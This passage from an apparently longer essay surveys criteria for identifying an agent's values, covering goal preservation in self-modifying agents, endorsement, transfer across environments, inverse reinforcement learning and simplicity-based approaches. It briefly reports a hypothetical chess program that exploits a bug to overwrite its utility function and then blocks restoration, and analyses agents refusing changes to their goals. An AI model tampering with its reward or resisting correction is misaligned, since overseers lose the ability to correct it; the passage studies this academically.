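| Version of the robot | Payoffs used to judge the result | Expected choice under the new table | Score if it accepts | Score if it refuses | Response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
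| Hedonistic | new | umbrella | 10 | 7 | accepts |
| Ignorant | current | no umbrella | 7 | 7 | indifferent |
| Realistic | current | umbrella | 6.6 | 7 | refuses |

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the danger with a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface, which lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns the highest score. A hedonistic program makes the replacement and then only needs to prevent anyone from restoring the old function. A realistic program keeps its original function because its future self would play worse chess with the new one.

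Everitt and colleagues' main theorem covers realistic agents. If such an agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later switches to will choose equally well by the original utility function. Switching to a policy that would choose badly after some observation would lower the agent's expected utility, because the model gives every observation a probability above zero. An agent choosing optimally therefore wouldn't make the switch, and the same reasoning applies at each later step. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already argued that an agent would not modify its utility function, but it assumed that the agent changes itself only for a strict improvement, while Everitt and colleagues let the agent break ties in any way.

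The theorem assumes that the agent knows what each modification would do, and that its beliefs and utility function don't depend on whether it has modified itself. The result holds only for situations the agent reaches, so a later policy might choose badly in situations that should never arise. Everitt and colleagues call it "nearly tautological" that realistic agents do well by their original utility function, since the formula already uses that function to evaluate the future. The theorem therefore assumes we know which function the agent uses to judge its future. An observer who uses refusal as a structural criterion has to infer that function, by offering changes to unlabelled registers and seeing which ones the agent turns down.

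### Offering the robot new registers

The realistic robot refuses the new payoff table because it compares 6.6 with 7. Suppose someone offers to change r1, the credence in rain, from 0.3 to 0.6 without any evidence. After the change, the robot would take the umbrella. But it decides on the offer while r1 is still 0.3, so it compares 6.6 with 7 again and refuses. A test based on refusal therefore can't distinguish this belief from the utility.

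A rain forecast would also raise r1 to 0.6, yet the robot would welcome a forecast. It assigns probability 0.35 to a forecast of rain, after which it would take the umbrella, for a score of 7.2. It assigns probability 0.65 to a dry forecast, which would lower its credence in rain to about 0.14, and it would then leave the umbrella, for a score of about 8.6. The average is about 8.1, which is better than the 7 it expects without a forecast. So the robot protects the way the number in r1 depends on evidence, while allowing evidence to change the number.

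The robot protects the forecast table r5 for the same reason. If both entries in r5 became 0.7, it would treat a rain forecast as equally likely in either weather and learn nothing from it. It would then leave the umbrella behind every time and expect 7 instead of 8.1. The robot would also refuse a change that made it choose the action with the lower score, so goal preservation applies to most of the algorithm.

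In some cases the robot has no reason to refuse a change to its utility. Suppose the offer is to halve the rain payoffs in r2, from 8 and 0 to 4 and 0, and leave r1 alone. This would raise the probability of rain above which the robot takes the umbrella from one third to one half. But with one forecast to come, its credence can only be 0.3, 0.6 or 0.14, and none of these lies between the two thresholds, so it would make the same choices with either table. The robot would be equally indifferent to swapping its credences and payoffs for the whole rescaled pair. The theorem allows this because it only requires later policies to choose equally well, whatever variables produce the choices.

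An agent can also have a utility function without defending it against change. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) studies agents meant to learn their values from people. In one example, an agent gives equal weight to two possible utility functions, one that counts cakes and one that counts deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask which function is right. If it judges everything by its present weights, a cake is worth 0.5 and three deaths are worth 1.5. Asking would lead to each outcome half the time, for an average of 1, so the agent causes the deaths without asking. If it instead judges each outcome by the weights it would have after the answer, asking is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, so it asks.

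That repair isn't enough if the agent can foresee the answer. An agent sure that it would hear "cake" expects only 1 from asking and again prefers not to know. Armstrong therefore proposed a condition modelled on Bayesian updating, under which an agent can't expect its own actions to shift the weights in a particular direction. The robot's credence meets this condition, because before a forecast, the average of the credences it might end up with is 0.3. He also described an "indifferent" agent, which maximises one utility function until a planned switch and another afterwards, and gains nothing by blocking or hastening the switch. This agent has a utility function at every moment, but a search for what it protects from the switch would miss it.

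### What steers reflection

The endorsement test finds nothing in the umbrella robot, because none of its registers is about its other registers. In Frankfurt's terms, the robot is a wanton. We can add a sixth register, r6, that scores each possible payoff table, and a reflection step in which the robot replaces the table in r2 with the highest-scoring one. Suppose r6 gives 5 to the present table and 9 to the one that always favours the umbrella. After reflection, the robot always takes the umbrella.

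If r6 holds the robot's own standards, its old payoffs were like the addict's craving. But if an umbrella manufacturer installed r6 to sell more umbrellas, the old payoffs are more plausibly the robot's values. The numbers and the arrows are the same in both cases. To find the robot's utility with this test, an observer must first know that r6 scores payoff tables by how good they are according to the robot, and a variable of that kind is already a utility, though for tables instead of weather.

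Adding an r7 to check r6 only moves the problem up a level. Christopher Norris, in *Frankfurt on Second-Order Desires and the Concept of a Person* (2010), considers the dilemmas raised by Frankfurt's essay largely self-imposed, but this difficulty arises for any test that lets a higher level make the final decision. Sobel reports that Michael Smith argued in *The Moral Problem* that followers of Hume have no reason to favour second-order desires over whichever desire is stronger.

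Brandt's approach adds only facts, but this may not avoid the difficulty. Full information about the weather would set r1 to 0 or 1 and leave r2 unchanged. This takes the updating test to its limit and has the same weakness, because the rescaled payoffs would also survive. People are more complicated, because vivid experience can change what they want for its own sake. The result may then depend on the order of the experiences, and some experiences can't be combined at all. In Sobel's example, someone who has experienced many possible first kisses can no longer experience another as a person who has never kissed anyone would. In an earlier paper, which Murphy (1999) quotes, Sobel argued that the limitations full information removes help shape our capacity to value things.

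Another option is to build principles into the reflection. Smith (1989), in the same symposium as Lewis's paper, proposed that an action is right if the agent would want to do it after reasoning by principles that lead from facts about the situation to conclusions about what is desirable. His example is a principle of limited altruism: if you can relieve someone's pain by doing something, doing it is desirable, other things being equal. All rational creatures who reasoned by valid principles of this kind would end up with the same desire. Lewis had already objected to classifying a disposition to value the right things as "a department of 'rationality'". Smith disagreed, but he accepted that if no such principles are valid, judgements that an action is right are, strictly speaking, false.

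Smith's proposal has an obvious drawback for someone examining a brain. A simulation that reasons by the principle of limited altruism will produce concern for other people's pain from almost any brain. That concern would come from the principle the observer put in, so the observer would learn little about the brain from it.

### Ku's rational utility function

June Ku instead tries to take the standards from the person, in a plan for an AI that works out human values from a causal model of the brain. Ku assumes that an earlier step has matched the brain to a decision algorithm with labelled credences and preferences. Ku's 2019 summary, *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*, defines a brain's "rational utility function" as the one its algorithm would arrive at if it made more optimal decisions while avoiding unrelated distortions of value.

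The "decisions" here are about what to value or how to decide, and the person's own higher-order standards determine which are optimal. Ku first tried to extract these standards from the brain and apply them directly, but came to think the brain was too messy for this. The later version simulates many ways the person's thinking could continue and combines the values they lead to. Ku gives more weight to continuations that better satisfy the person's higher-order standards without too much unrelated distortion. Limiting distortion should keep the result from being a stranger's values. The first version produced only rankings of outcomes, which, as with the umbrella, don't settle choices under uncertainty. After a reader pointed this out, Ku agreed to extend the utility functions to gambles.

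Another reader asked how anyone could tell a distortion from a value, since "one person's bias may be another person's taste", and added that much of what makes a person unique may lie in the distortions. Ku replied that a distortion is any change in values that doesn't come from satisfying the person's higher-order standards. Ku expected this to cover noise, bias and mere association, but didn't make them part of the definition. A standard that loses out to others in reflection is like an outweighed reason, not a distortion. Since the standards differ from person to person, Ku doesn't expect everyone's values to converge.

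This is a structural answer to the objection, given the higher-order standards. In the robot with r6, a change to r2 that comes through r6 counts as reflection, and a change caused by a faulty memory chip counts as distortion. An observer can tell them apart by following the arrows. But the answer gives full authority to whatever occupies r6's position, including the umbrella manufacturer's register, unless some further standard rejects it. Ku accepts that we can evaluate a higher-order standard only by other higher-order standards, or by the same one applied to itself. The phrase "too much" also leaves open how much distortion to accept in exchange for satisfying the standards better.

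Another worry is that people's moral views may depend more on their social surroundings than on any fundamental standards. Some people, for example, compete for status in groups that reward them for never changing their minds. Ku answered that the method ignores such influences and follows only the correct reasoning from a person's standards. Ku contrasted this with Paul Christiano's 2012 proposal to simulate the whole person, which would reproduce the person's biases along with their moral reasoning. Ku's reply works if the standards are definite enough to reason from. If they leave most moral questions open, removing the social influences could remove most of the person's moral views.

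### Why idealize?

Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, asked why anyone who bases value on desires should look at improved desires instead of actual ones. He compared this with checking a watch's battery, which makes sense because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be correct and nobody would have a reason to check. Improving people's desires likewise makes sense if desires detect what is good independently of them, but the accounts in question hold that desires make things good. Enoch concluded that defenders of these accounts have a natural reason to rely on actual desires, but then the doomed marriage counts as good for the woman who wants it. If they switch to informed desires to avoid this result, they are adjusting the theory to fit answers they already had.

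One possible defence, which Lewis had suggested, is that we already treat informed desires as more authoritative. When we are unsure whether something would be good for us, we try to imagine it more fully. Enoch replied that this habit makes best sense if people assume, perhaps wrongly, that there are independent facts about value to detect. He made an exception for revisionary accounts, which admit that ordinary thinking about value is confused and offer informed desires as a replacement. Sobel remarks that many prominent defenders of informed desires, including Lewis and Brandt, had presented their accounts in this way, so the exception greatly weakens Enoch's conclusion.

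The blog post *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006) argues that if your disapproval were enough to make something wrong for you, you could never be mistaken and reflection would be pointless. This is a good reason to want some form of idealization, but it doesn't answer Enoch's challenge. He agrees that relying on actual desires gives bad results, but objects that avoiding those results can't be the only reason for idealizing.

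Sobel's own reply is more direct. To find out which flavour of ice cream someone likes best, we might vary the order of the flavours and have them cleanse their palate between samples. We can design this test without any view about which flavour should win, because it is meant to give the taster an accurate impression of each one. Information likewise gives people a more accurate impression of what they desire. It clarifies what an option would be like, which isn't a fact about value. If a woman wants a marriage only because she pictures it wrongly, then in a sense she doesn't want that marriage.

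Sobel also denies that actual desires are the natural starting point. In Enoch's view, they connect a person's good to the person as she is. But people can feel alienated from desires they actually have, and seldom from those they would have if they knew more. Visitors who ask local people about restaurants, for example, don't worry that the answers will give them alien desires. Enoch replies to Sobel in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

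Sobel's reply seems right about information. It supports correcting the robot's credences, and would support correcting a person's false picture of an option, but it doesn't support replacing r2 with the table that r6 prefers. Sobel himself says that an idealization loses this justification to the extent that it can't promise an accurate forecast. The unwilling addict may know exactly what taking the drug is like and still crave it, so accuracy gives no reason to count his wish to abstain and disregard his craving. Enoch had asked Robert Noggle for such a reason, since Noggle privileged the desires with which a person identifies more strongly. Accounts that use Frankfurt's volitions or Ku's higher-order standards need one too.

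### Structure and authority

Whether a person endorses a desire is partly a structural fact. With white-box access and suitable labels, an observer could discover that the person's brain contains states about their own desires, and that these states strengthen some desires and weaken others. The observer could also predict what the person would want after an hour or a year of reflection. But these findings would not establish whether the states about desires are the person's values.

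A man whose upbringing has made him ashamed of wanting to sing might want to sing and also want to stop wanting to. His desires are arranged like the unwilling addict's, with a second-order desire opposing a first-order one. Yet many people would say that the craving isn't truly the addict's own, while the singer's desire to sing is his own and the shame isn't. The arrangement is the same in both cases, so this difference must come from what people think about drugs and singing.

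A defender could say that full reflection would remove the man's shame because it would conflict with his other standards. That may be true of some people, but others have standards that all support the shame. *The Primacy of the Passions* puts less weight on levels and holds that value consists in the order and structure that reflection and deliberation give to desires. This avoids having to trust the top level. But the singer could put his desires in order by giving up either singing or the shame, and the aim of order gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

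Predicting behaviour gives no reason to use endorsement as the criterion, since the unwilling addict takes the drug despite rejecting the desire for it. Our concept of a value gives the criterion some support, because people distinguish what they value from what they merely crave. The strongest argument for it is that others should help people live by their own standards instead of by their impulses. Many people would accept this, and it is less presumptuous than a fixed list of good things. But it is a normative assumption about which part of a person's mind should have authority, and the observer has to make it before the results of reflection can count as the person's values.

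## 1981 to 2026: values as what carries over to new situations

Someone who moves to another city takes a new route to work and shops in different places, because those plans depended on where she lived, but she probably still likes the same music. The transfer criterion locates the utility in whatever stays the same when an agent's situation changes. Unlike the endorsement criterion, it doesn't require the agent to have attitudes towards its own desires, so researchers can apply it to rats as well as people.

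### Rats and food that made them ill

A rat may press a lever because it wants food and has learned that pressing produces it, which psychologists call goal-directed action. Or it may press out of habit, because past rewards have linked the sight of the lever to pressing, regardless of what pressing now produces. As long as the food stays good, the rat behaves the same way in both cases, just as the umbrella robot behaves like the one that only follows the instruction "take the umbrella when the forecast is rain".

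Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, separated the two by making the food unpleasant. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and gave them a second food whether or not they pressed. They then gave one group an aversion to the food from the lever and a control group an aversion to the free food. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, write that the rats had pressed for sucrose pellets and that the aversion came from lithium chloride injections, which made them ill.

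In the final test the rats could press the lever again, but it delivered nothing, so they couldn't learn from the test that pressing led to food they now disliked. The rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the controls. The controls had an equally strong aversion to the other food, so a general loss of appetite doesn't explain the difference. The rats that pressed less must have combined two facts they had learned at different times, that the lever gives this food and that this food is bad. A habit couldn't have produced this result, because pressing had always been rewarded.

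Adams found a year later that the effect depends on training. Rats with much more practice at the lever did not press less after the food became unpleasant. Their pressing had carried over to the new situation, but it no longer showed that they wanted the food. An observer therefore can't treat everything that carries over as a value, because habits carry over too. The observer can use the devaluation test to identify habits and exclude them.

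Even in goal-directed rats, the test may not find a single value. Balleine and colleagues trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in sequence, a chain pull and a lever press, for a sugar solution. Half were made ill by an injection straight after tasting the sugar. The others had the injection six hours later, too late to put them off the sugar. In a test without sugar the next day, the rats injected straight away performed the second action less than the others did, but the first just as much. In another experiment, the first action declined only in rats that had tasted the sugar again since their illness. So on the day after the illness, a low value for sugar seems to have controlled the second action while a high value still controlled the first.

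People can be in the same position. The blog post *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* retells Dickinson's story about a holiday in Sicily. He ate watermelon one afternoon, drank too much wine and was sick that evening. The next morning he set off to find more watermelon, and felt no nausea until he could see the stalls.

### Salt or bodily balance?

In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) changed the rats' appetite for salt instead of changing the food. They taught 12 rats that whenever a metal lever came out of the wall, a salt solution about three times as strong as seawater squirted into their mouths. The rats learned to turn away from the lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall. After at least 50 such pairings, the researchers injected drugs that brought on a strong appetite for salt,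 a state the rats had never been in. The next day the lever came out without any salt. The first time it appeared, the rats went up to it, sniffed it and nibbled it. Their interest in a lever that predicted sugar didn't change, and they still ignored one that predicted nothing. When their sodium levels had recovered, much of the attraction disappeared, although they hadn't tasted the strong solution since the day of the test.

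The rats had never experienced that salt as pleasant, so they can't have learned its new value from experience. Robinson and Berridge explain the change with a model in which the pull of a cue depends on a learned value r and a factor κ for the current state of the brain. For a single cue, with later events left out, it comes to

V = r + log κ

In the normal state κ is 1, so its logarithm is 0 and the learned value is unchanged. If r is −2 and salt appetite raises κ to 55, the logarithm rises to about 4 and V becomes about +2. The register for r would still contain −2, so a search for what stayed the same would return a value that no longer matches what the rat wants. The better candidate is the whole rule for combining r and κ.

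Another possibility is that the rats always valued bodily balance rather than salt itself. Suppose a rat's ideal sodium level is 10 units and its reward is the reduction in its distance from that level. A dose of 4 units takes a healthy rat from 10 to 14, for a reward of −4. The same dose takes a depleted rat from 5 to 9, which cuts the distance from 5 to 1, for a reward of +4. A single fixed function then explains both the disgust and the craving. *Computational Mechanisms of Osmoregulation* (2022) and *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) describe models of this kind. The 2022 model reproduces how rats both approach and avoid salt. It also fits experiments in which salt went straight into the stomach, provided that taste predicts changes in the body.

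Rats don't always use the means they know to pursue balance, which suggests that they don't value balance in general. *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* compares the salt result with work by Dickinson and Balleine. Hungry rats learned that a lever gave sugar water and a chain gave food pellets. When they were later thirsty but no longer hungry, the rats pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain. Only rats that had previously drunk sugar water while thirsty preferred the lever. Robinson and Berridge likewise mention earlier studies in which rats short of salt failed to perform actions that would have gotten them salt.

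The post suggests that inborn circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem contain rules such as "if short of salt, salt is good", and that these circuits respond only to what the rat expects within moments. In the salt experiment, the cue came seconds before the taste, whereas a rat at the sugar-water lever still had to walk to the drink and open a flap. This is one hypothesis among several, but if it is right, no variable in the rat represents how good balance is. Balance would explain why the circuits evolved, and a model that rewards balance could still predict much of what rats do.

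### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Computer scientists took up transfer for practical reasons. In reinforcement learning, a machine learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The reward is a number for each step and plays the role of utility. The dynamics of the environment determine which state follows each action. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) defined the reverse problem, inverse reinforcement learning, as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour.

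They wanted the reward instead of a copy of the policy because they considered the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", as quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*. A policy for driving through one town is of little use in another, but a reward for arriving quickly without hitting anyone applies in both. This gives an engineer a reason to look for a reward, but it doesn't establish that the driver has an internal reward function.

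Many rewards lead to the same best policy, however. Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell identified an important family of them in 1999. Take any function Φ that gives a number to each state, and change the reward for going from state s to state s′ by action a to

r̂(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount on later steps. Each state the agent passes through contributes Φ once when it enters and loses it again when it leaves, so over a whole journey these terms cancel, apart from −Φ of the starting state. Every route from the same start gains or loses the same amount, so the best route stays the best. Engineers call this reward shaping and use it to speed up learning, since it can give a machine early credit for promising steps. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note the other half of the result, that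 without prior knowledge of the dynamics no other kind of added term is guaranteed to preserve the best policy.

Suppose the robot walks to an office. If it turns left at home, it goes through a covered arcade. If it turns right, it goes through a park and gets wet, for a reward of −3. All other rewards are 0, and there is no discounting. We then shape the reward with Φ equal to 5 for the arcade and 0 everywhere else, and record the result as a reward for each action in each state. Turning left at home now has a reward of 5, and walking on from the arcade has a reward of −5. Then roadworks swap the two exits, so left leads to the park.

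| | Left, old map | Right, old map | Left, new map | Right, new map |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True reward | 0 | −3 | −3 | 0 |
| Shaped reward | 5 − 5 = 0 | 0 − 3 = −3 | 5 − 3 = 2 | 0 − 5 = −5 |

On the old map, the two rewards produce the same behavior. On the new one, the shaped reward sends the robot left, into the wet park. The 5 for turning left was part of a plan, because turning left was good only while it led to the arcade. If the bonus had been for entering the arcade instead, it would have applied to whichever turn led there after the exits moved.

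Fu and colleagues argue that a learned reward is safer if it depends only on the current state, because such a reward cannot include a bonus for an action such as turning left. They prove that their method recovers the true reward up to a constant if the true reward also depends only on the state and the dynamics satisfy a condition that makes it possible to separate the contributions of the current and next states. The recovered reward then gives the right policy under any dynamics. In their experiments, rewards learned with this restriction still produced good or nearly optimal behaviour after a large change in the environment, while methods that ignored shaping failed.

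The restriction is a serious drawback for a structural criterion. It in effect assumes that the agent cares only about what state it is in and not about what it does, which excludes values such as a rule against stealing.

### More than one environment

The alternative is to watch the agent in different surroundings. If the robot turns right after the roadworks, it can't be using the shaped reward in the table. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) confirms in a very general setting that behaviour under fixed dynamics can't distinguish a reward from its shaped versions, or from rewards that differ only in situations that never arise. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier work could resolve the ambiguity with as few as two environments, if their dynamics differed enough.

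Villin and colleagues then ask which environments to pick. Their method first cycles through all the available ones to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then collects demonstrations in the environments where the best policy depends most on the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. In their experiments, this needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives they tested.

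This is progress on the first question about the criterion, whether it picks out one variable. But the guarantees hold only if the expert acts optimally in each environment, with a known amount of randomness, which requires knowing the dynamics. For an imperfect expert, the error grows with the imperfection. The reward must also be a weighted sum of features that the observer has listed in advance. If the list contains speed and wetness but not beauty, the method can't discover that a walker prefers the park because it is pretty.

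Knowing the utility doesn't make the agent predictable either. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask what an agent will do outside the environment where it trained. They assume that the observer sees the agent's decisions, their results and the utility it gets, and that the agent's beliefs about the effects of its decisions are correct in the training environment.

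In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, for five equally common types of patient. During training, only types 1 and 4 have blood pressure at a certain level. A second drug then brings everyone to that level. The AI has never seen types 2, 3 and 5 at that level, so different beliefs about them fit its training data. If it believes that treatment 1 will work for types 3 and 5 and that treatment 0 will work for none of the three, it expects overall success rates of 80% for treatment 1 and 20% for treatment 0. If it believes that treatment 0 will work for all three and treatment 1 for none, it expects 40% for treatment 1 and 80% for treatment 0. It would therefore choose treatment 1 in the first case and treatment 0 in the second, although both sets of beliefs fit everything it did in training.

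Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when an observer can rule out a decision after a change of this kind. Data from several environments narrow the possibilities. But if the AI learns that some part of the environment has changed but not how, the observer can't rule out any decision. The same is true if the AI is pursuing an unknown substitute for the utility in the data. If the observer knows something about how the substitute relates to that utility, they can again make limited predictions.

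An observer who believes the AI's utility is patients' health might therefore see a surprising choice in the new environment and conclude that the utility is something else. That conclusion would be wrong if the AI just had different beliefs about types 2, 3 and 5. With white-box access, the observer could read the AI's model of the patients, but would first have to find which variables hold it.

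Other theorems recover beliefs from behaviour. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes a result by Richens, Everitt and David Abel about agents that can achieve a wide range of goals involving many steps. An algorithm can extract a model of the environment from such an agent's policy. The model's error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of sub-goals chained together in each goal. The theorem takes the goals as given, whereas inverse reinforcement learning takes the agent's knowledge of the environment as given. Combining the two doesn't recover both the goals and the knowledge, because each method needs the other's output as its input.

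### The umbrella robot in a new town

The rescaled pair, which gives the umbrella robot a higher credence in rain and smaller payoffs when it rains, survived the updating test. Now move the robot to a town where rain has probability 0.4 and there are no forecasts. With the original payoffs of 8, 6, 0 and 10, the scores are

Umbrella: 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 6 = 6.8

No umbrella: 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 10 = 6

With the rescaled payoffs of 4, 6, 0 and 10, they are

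Umbrella: 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 6 = 5.2

No umbrella: 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 10 = 6

In the new town, the robot should take its umbrella according to the original table but not according to the rescaled one. The tables differ there because the robot's credence of 0.4 lies between their thresholds of 1/3 and 1/2, and none of its credences at home did. If the robot takes its umbrella, the transfer test seems to have distinguished the two tables, which the updating test couldn't do.

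But this calculation assumes a credence in rain of 0.4 on both readings. On the rescaled reading, the robot doubled the odds of rain at home, and it may keep doing so in the new town. The true odds there are 4:6, so the robot would act on 8:6, a credence of about 0.57. The scores become 4.9 with the umbrella and 4.3 without it, and the robot takes the umbrella after all. A defender of the rescaled pair can say that the robot exaggerates the chance of rain wherever it goes and doesn't much mind getting wet.

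Offering the robot bets wouldn't settle which reading is right. Suppose it can choose between a prize if it rains and the same prize if it stays dry. On the original reading, it bets on dry weather because it thinks rain is less likely. On the rescaled reading, it thinks rain is more likely, but anything it gets in the rain is worth only half as much to it, so it still bets on dry weather.

The test therefore works only if we already know which credences are accurate and that the robot holds them. With white-box access, we can see that r1 contained 0.3 at home and contains 0.4 here, in line with the rainfall records. We can reasonably conclude that r1 is the credence and that nothing is missing from it. Such charity is reasonable for a simple robot in a town it knows well, but riskier for people. A woman who refuses to fly may overestimate the chance of a crash, or she may know the chance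 and dread crashing more than most people do. If we assume that her credences are accurate, we misread any mistake she is making as a preference. Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result for irrational agents is a more general form of this problem.

### Which situations count as new?

The transfer criterion also needs someone to decide what counts as a new situation and how the robot should carry on in it. Suppose it snows in the new town. The robot's table has entries for rain and for dry weather. If its sensor classifies snow as dry because no water is falling, the robot leaves its umbrella at home and comes back wet from the snow. We can call this a mistake only if we have already decided that the robot's real concern was getting wet. The table has no entry for wetness. It gives a low number to being without an umbrella in "rain", and the sensor determines what "rain" includes.

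The philosopher Sara Aronowitz argued in 2024 that in creatures like us, the way an agent divides up the possibilities is part of what it values. Her main example is Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and later became an atheist. Her conscious thoughts, feelings and speech are now secular, but she still asks herself "meat or dairy?" when she plans lunch, and she still divides days at sunset. These divisions affect what she does, because someone who asks "meat or dairy?" may end up with a different meal from someone who asks "spicy or not?".

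An engineer could design a machine whose divisions only reflect its goals. For example, the engineer could fix the reward for a robot that walks through hedge mazes, then choose the simplest map that lets it do well. Anyone who knew the reward, the mazes and the computation each map required could work out which map the engineer chose, so the map would add nothing to the robot's values. Aronowitz argues that human divisions, by contrast, come partly from language, culture and personal history. She cites work by Johannes Gerwien and Christiane von Stutterheim, who found that French speakers watching videos were more likely than German speakers to mark the start of a new event when something changed direction. She concludes that such divisions make their own contribution to valuing, because they don't follow from people's current rewards and they constrain and reveal what a person could be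 aiming at.

Aronowitz illustrates the practical difference with Hamza, who always picks the option he thinks is best for birds. When he buys windows, he compares single and double panes. He knows that a visible coating protects birds much better, but he doesn't use this fact when he sets out his options. If values are only rewards, Hamza fully values birds and ought to divide the options differently. Aronowitz instead considers him ambivalent about birds, and thinks he could become consistent by changing either his explicit values or how he divides the options.

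Aronowitz has good evidence that these divisions have independent sources, though she knows of no study that has looked for a person's past values in them. Her claim that they are values is harder to accept. The rats with long training kept pressing for food they had reason to avoid, but few people would say that they valued pressing. Masha's question about meat and dairy may be a similar habit. We could test this by pointing it out to her. If she shrugged and stopped asking, that would suggest a habit, but if she felt she was losing something, Aronowitz's description would fit better. Hamza's case looks even more like an oversight, because he would presumably thank anyone who reminded him about the coating.

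A weaker conclusion holds despite these doubts, and it still matters for the search. Even if r2 holds the robot's values, its four numbers mean nothing without the division of the weather into rain and dry. If someone copied the numbers into another machine whose sensor counted snow as rain, that machine would behave differently from the robot despite having the same "utility".

### Values that depend on context

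The criterion may also reject real values because they don't carry over. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018) describes alliesthesia, the way a reward changes with the state of the body. Food is better when we are hungry, and warmth is better when we are cold. One underlying concern, such as comfort, could plausibly stay the same in these cases. Other cases are harder to unify. A judge may value strict impartiality in court and think it would be terrible to treat her own children as impartially as she treats defendants. She doesn't have to regard either attitude as a means to some further goal that she holds in both places.

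We could save the criterion by putting the context into the outcome. The judge would have one constant utility function, which gives a high value to impartiality-in-court and a low value to impartiality-at-home. Likewise, salt-when-depleted and salt-when-healthy would be different outcomes for the rat. But if any feature of a situation can go into the outcome, then every agent's values carry over, whatever it does. A robot that took its umbrella in one town and left it in another, with the same chance of rain, would value dryness-in-the-first-town more. We then couldn't use its behaviour in the first town to predict its behaviour in the second.

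A useful version of the transfer test has to include some features in the outcome and exclude others. Most people would include the judge's courtroom but not the name of the robot's town. They can defend this by saying that a judge's role gives her a reason to act differently, while a town's name gives the robot none. That is a view about what is worth caring about, and an observer needs it before they can use the test to distinguish a value that depends on context from one that has changed.

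## 2017 to 2024: values as the shortest description

The fourth criterion selects the shortest description of an agent that separates what it wants from how it tries to get it. It applies Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest theory that fits the facts, to values. For example, a robot's behavior might fit both a dislike of getting wet and a dislike of getting wet only in a town with a certain name. An observer might choose the first because it is simpler, without asking whether a town's name is worth caring about.

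### Measuring simplicity

The usual measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the thing. A one-line program can print a million zeros, so their complexity is low. There is almost certainly no short program that prints the results of a million coin tosses.

Suppose the umbrella robot now hears one of 100 forecasts each morning, and each leads to a different credence in rain. Its policy is a list of 100 answers, "umbrella" or "no umbrella", which takes 100 bits (binary digits) to write out. A program can be shorter if some rule generates the list, but few lists have such a rule. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible lists and fewer than 2⁹⁰ programs shorter than 90 bits, so fewer than one list in a thousand has a program that short. *Goals and short descriptions* contrasts such incompressible lists with policies from reinforcement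 learning, which we can describe by a training algorithm and a reward. A short description may therefore be a sign of a goal, but it isn't proof, because "always take the umbrella" is even shorter and need not serve any goal.

The length of a program also depends on the programming language. For any two languages A and B,

K_A(x) ≤ K_B(x) + c

where K_A(x) is the complexity of x in language A, and c is the length of a program in A that can run programs written in B. The constant c is the same for every x, so it hardly matters for very long descriptions. But it can be as large as we like, and it can decide a comparison between two particular candidates. As Armstrong and Mindermann point out, someone could design a language in which their favourite answer has the program "0" and every rival has an extremely long one. Which languages count as reasonable is a long-standing open problem.

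An observer must also decide what the short description should describe. It could be the agent's behaviour, which for the robot is the list of 100 answers. It could be the agent's inner workings, meaning the contents of every register and how they change. June Ku makes compression one of the requirements for matching a brain to a decision algorithm. Or it could be the agent's reward signals, the internal numbers that record how well things have just gone. The choice affects the result, and most of the debate has been about behaviour.

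### Any reward fits any behaviour

In their proof, Armstrong and Mindermann divide an agent into two parts. The reward function R gives a number to each action in each state. The planner p takes a reward function and returns a policy, so it contains all of the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. A planner-reward pair is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π. They assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, including what the agent would do in situations that never arise, so watching the agent for longer would add no information.

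First, every reward function fits every policy, because given any R and any π, we can choose a planner that ignores R and always returns π. A robot that loves getting wet but plans badly can behave just like one that hates getting wet and plans well. This ambiguity would make it dangerous for an AI to act on the reward it attributes to someone. The AI's regret is how far it falls short of the best possible result, measured by that person's true reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann use a 2017 result by Tom Everitt and others to show that for any policy the AI follows, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half of the worst possible.

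Results like this usually disappear once we favour simple hypotheses, so the next step is to look for simple pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three degenerate pairs, which fit all the behaviour but reveal nothing useful about what the agent wants. For the original robot, which takes the umbrella after a rain forecast and leaves it after a dry one, they are:

| Pair | Planner | Rewards after a rain forecast (umbrella, none) | Rewards after a dry forecast (umbrella, none) |
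| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (p_π, 0) | ignores the reward and returns the robot's policy | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| (p_g, R_π) | takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| (−p_g, −R_π) | takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1, 0 | 0, −1 |

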